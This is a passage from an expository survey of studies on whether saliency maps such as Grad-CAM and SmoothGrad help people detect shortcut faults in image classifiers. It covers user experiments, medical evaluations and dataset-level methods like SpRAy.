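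Whether a map can show an artefact that is missing from the image may depend on where the artefact usually appears. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to use a marker in one corner. On images without the marker, Grad-CAM's peak still fell in that corner 92 per cent of the time, and the gradient map's peak 56 per cent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that mistook a sheep for a cow because it had learned to use a red patch. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch, which was absent from the photograph, but tracing the error back to the training images did. A highlighted empty corner is at best a hint, and only to a user who thinks to ask what appeared there in the training images.

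### A classifier in place of the user

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that SSIM scores are hard to interpret. They invented an ideal map, which marks the artefact exactly when it should, and a map of pure noise. On the first comparison in the table above, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the noise map 0.965. On the other two comparisons, both maps scored at least 0.99, which would mean that even a perfect map fails.

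Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-drawn shapes, then trained the classifier to tell from a single map whether the network that produced it was faulty or sound. They tested it on maps from networks it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Artefact | Accuracy on all images (%) | Images of the affected class, artefact absent (%) |
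|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 83.7 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 90.1 |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7 | 85.7 |

So the maps contain information about the fault, even when the artefact isn't visible. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see it. The classifier also had a large advantage, because it trained on maps from 140 networks, each labelled with the right answer. It learned what one particular fault looks like from examples that a user who fears an unknown fault doesn't have.

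### What people conclude from maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's answers and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
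|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on a planted background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These median ratings suggest that gradient and SmoothGrad maps discouraged testers from recommending the network that relied on backgrounds. Most testers said its maps had not highlighted what they expected. Some recommended it anyway, and the ratings varied widely. Testers rejected the mislabelled network more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The results include no group without maps, so they don't show how much the maps affected the ratings.

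The 2022 study did include such a group. Only some of its 200 participants were warned about possible artefacts. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound network a median of 4 and the faulty one 3, while people who saw only the answers gave both 4. The maps thus seem to have raised some doubt, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that no group's median amounted to a rejection. Even with a warning, the SmoothGrad group gave the faulty network a 3. Only people who had the warning and used TCAV, which measures a network's dependence on a concept that the user supplies, gave it a 2.

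In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps help people catch individual mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a single answer from the model with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. When the explanations were Grad-CAM maps for bird images, people accepted 72.4 per cent of the right answers and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

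In a harder task, people saw four possible answers for a picture, each with its own map but without its name, and chose the one they thought correct. Guessing would give 25 per cent. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. They identified the answer the network had chosen 69.2 per cent of the time when it was right and 53.6 per cent when it was wrong. The maps therefore mostly showed people which class the network preferred, which is the correct answer only when the network is right.

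People's confidence in the answers had almost no correlation with how well the maps located the object. Participants still valued explanations, and to give them up they wanted a network that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings and for hiding some of the information that prototype networks use. These objections hardly affect the multiple-choice results for Grad-CAM.

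### When maps helped

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with 1,150 participants. People studied five images with the network's answers and maps, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. They repeated this twice with other images. The researchers divided their accuracy by that of people who had never seen maps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped.

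| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first network used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. With Grad-CAM, people predicted its answers correctly about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent without maps. SmoothGrad and occlusion also improved people's predictions significantly. Nobody had told them about the background, so maps can reveal an unknown fault, at least when the network relies on a large region that people can name.

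The second network separated two families of leaves that amateurs can't tell apart by shape. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, but Grad-CAM did not. The third task used two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confuses, kit fox and red fox, and no map helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which regions the network uses but not what it detects in them. Knowing the region is enough for the huskies, but for the foxes, learning that the network uses the ears doesn't help unless one also knows which ear shape counts for which fox. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But there were only three tasks, so other differences between them could explain this pattern.

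Colin and colleagues also found that deletion scores did not predict which maps helped people, and maps with better scores may even have helped less. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a map will help someone understand a network. This doesn't prove that faithfulness is useless to users, because the deletion ranking of methods depends so much on the replacement value.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

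Recent studies often ask people which maps they prefer. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people preferred the new method's maps in 70.7 per cent of 2,675 comparisons. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 students rated maps for sufficiency and trust. Such judgements measure plausibility, and people could give high ratings to maps from a network with a well-hidden fault.

Other studies measure decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) asked people to check whether software had correctly aligned X-rays with 3D scans. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, 71 per cent with an AI's verdict, and 68 per cent with the verdict and explanations. They trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, but with or without them, they often failed to overrule it when it was wrong.

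Some medical results are more favourable to maps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they read the same 912 images first without maps and then with them, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that, on one photograph, clinicians who saw a map improved more than those who saw only the AI's answer. The map drew attention to the slant of the eyes, a typical sign of the patient's genetic syndrome. The AI was right in that case, so the map helped clinicians agree with it, which is a different skill from catching its errors.

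Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps could help catch errors without human readers. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital and two others, in the USA and Vietnam. For each map, they measured how strongly the map's score was concentrated in the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's own confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between concentration and correct answers reversed between hospitals, so adding the measure made the detector worse at the new site.

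### Searching many maps, or none

Looking for an unknown fault one map at a time is slow. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes SpRAy, a method that sorts the maps of a whole dataset into groups so that unusual ones stand out. Researchers used it to find faults such as reliance on the watermark in the horse photographs. A person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault, and false alarms in the maps carry over into SpRAy's results.

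In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) add up each map's scores over named parts, such as a Chihuahua's eyes, and tabulate them across many images. They report that the tables reveal reliance on backgrounds and watermarks even when accuracy on unfamiliar images hardly changes. When the maps and the accuracy test conflict in this way, the reliance needs to be confirmed by another method, such as erasing the watermark and checking the logits. A fault without a named region, such as blur, would not have a row in the table.

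*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that automates the direct approach. The agent writes code for an experiment on the classifier, studies the outputs, revises its hypotheses and repeats until it is confident. One of the paper's examples is a dog classifier that gives white dogs higher scores. A saliency map would probably highlight the dog, so a user would see nothing wrong.
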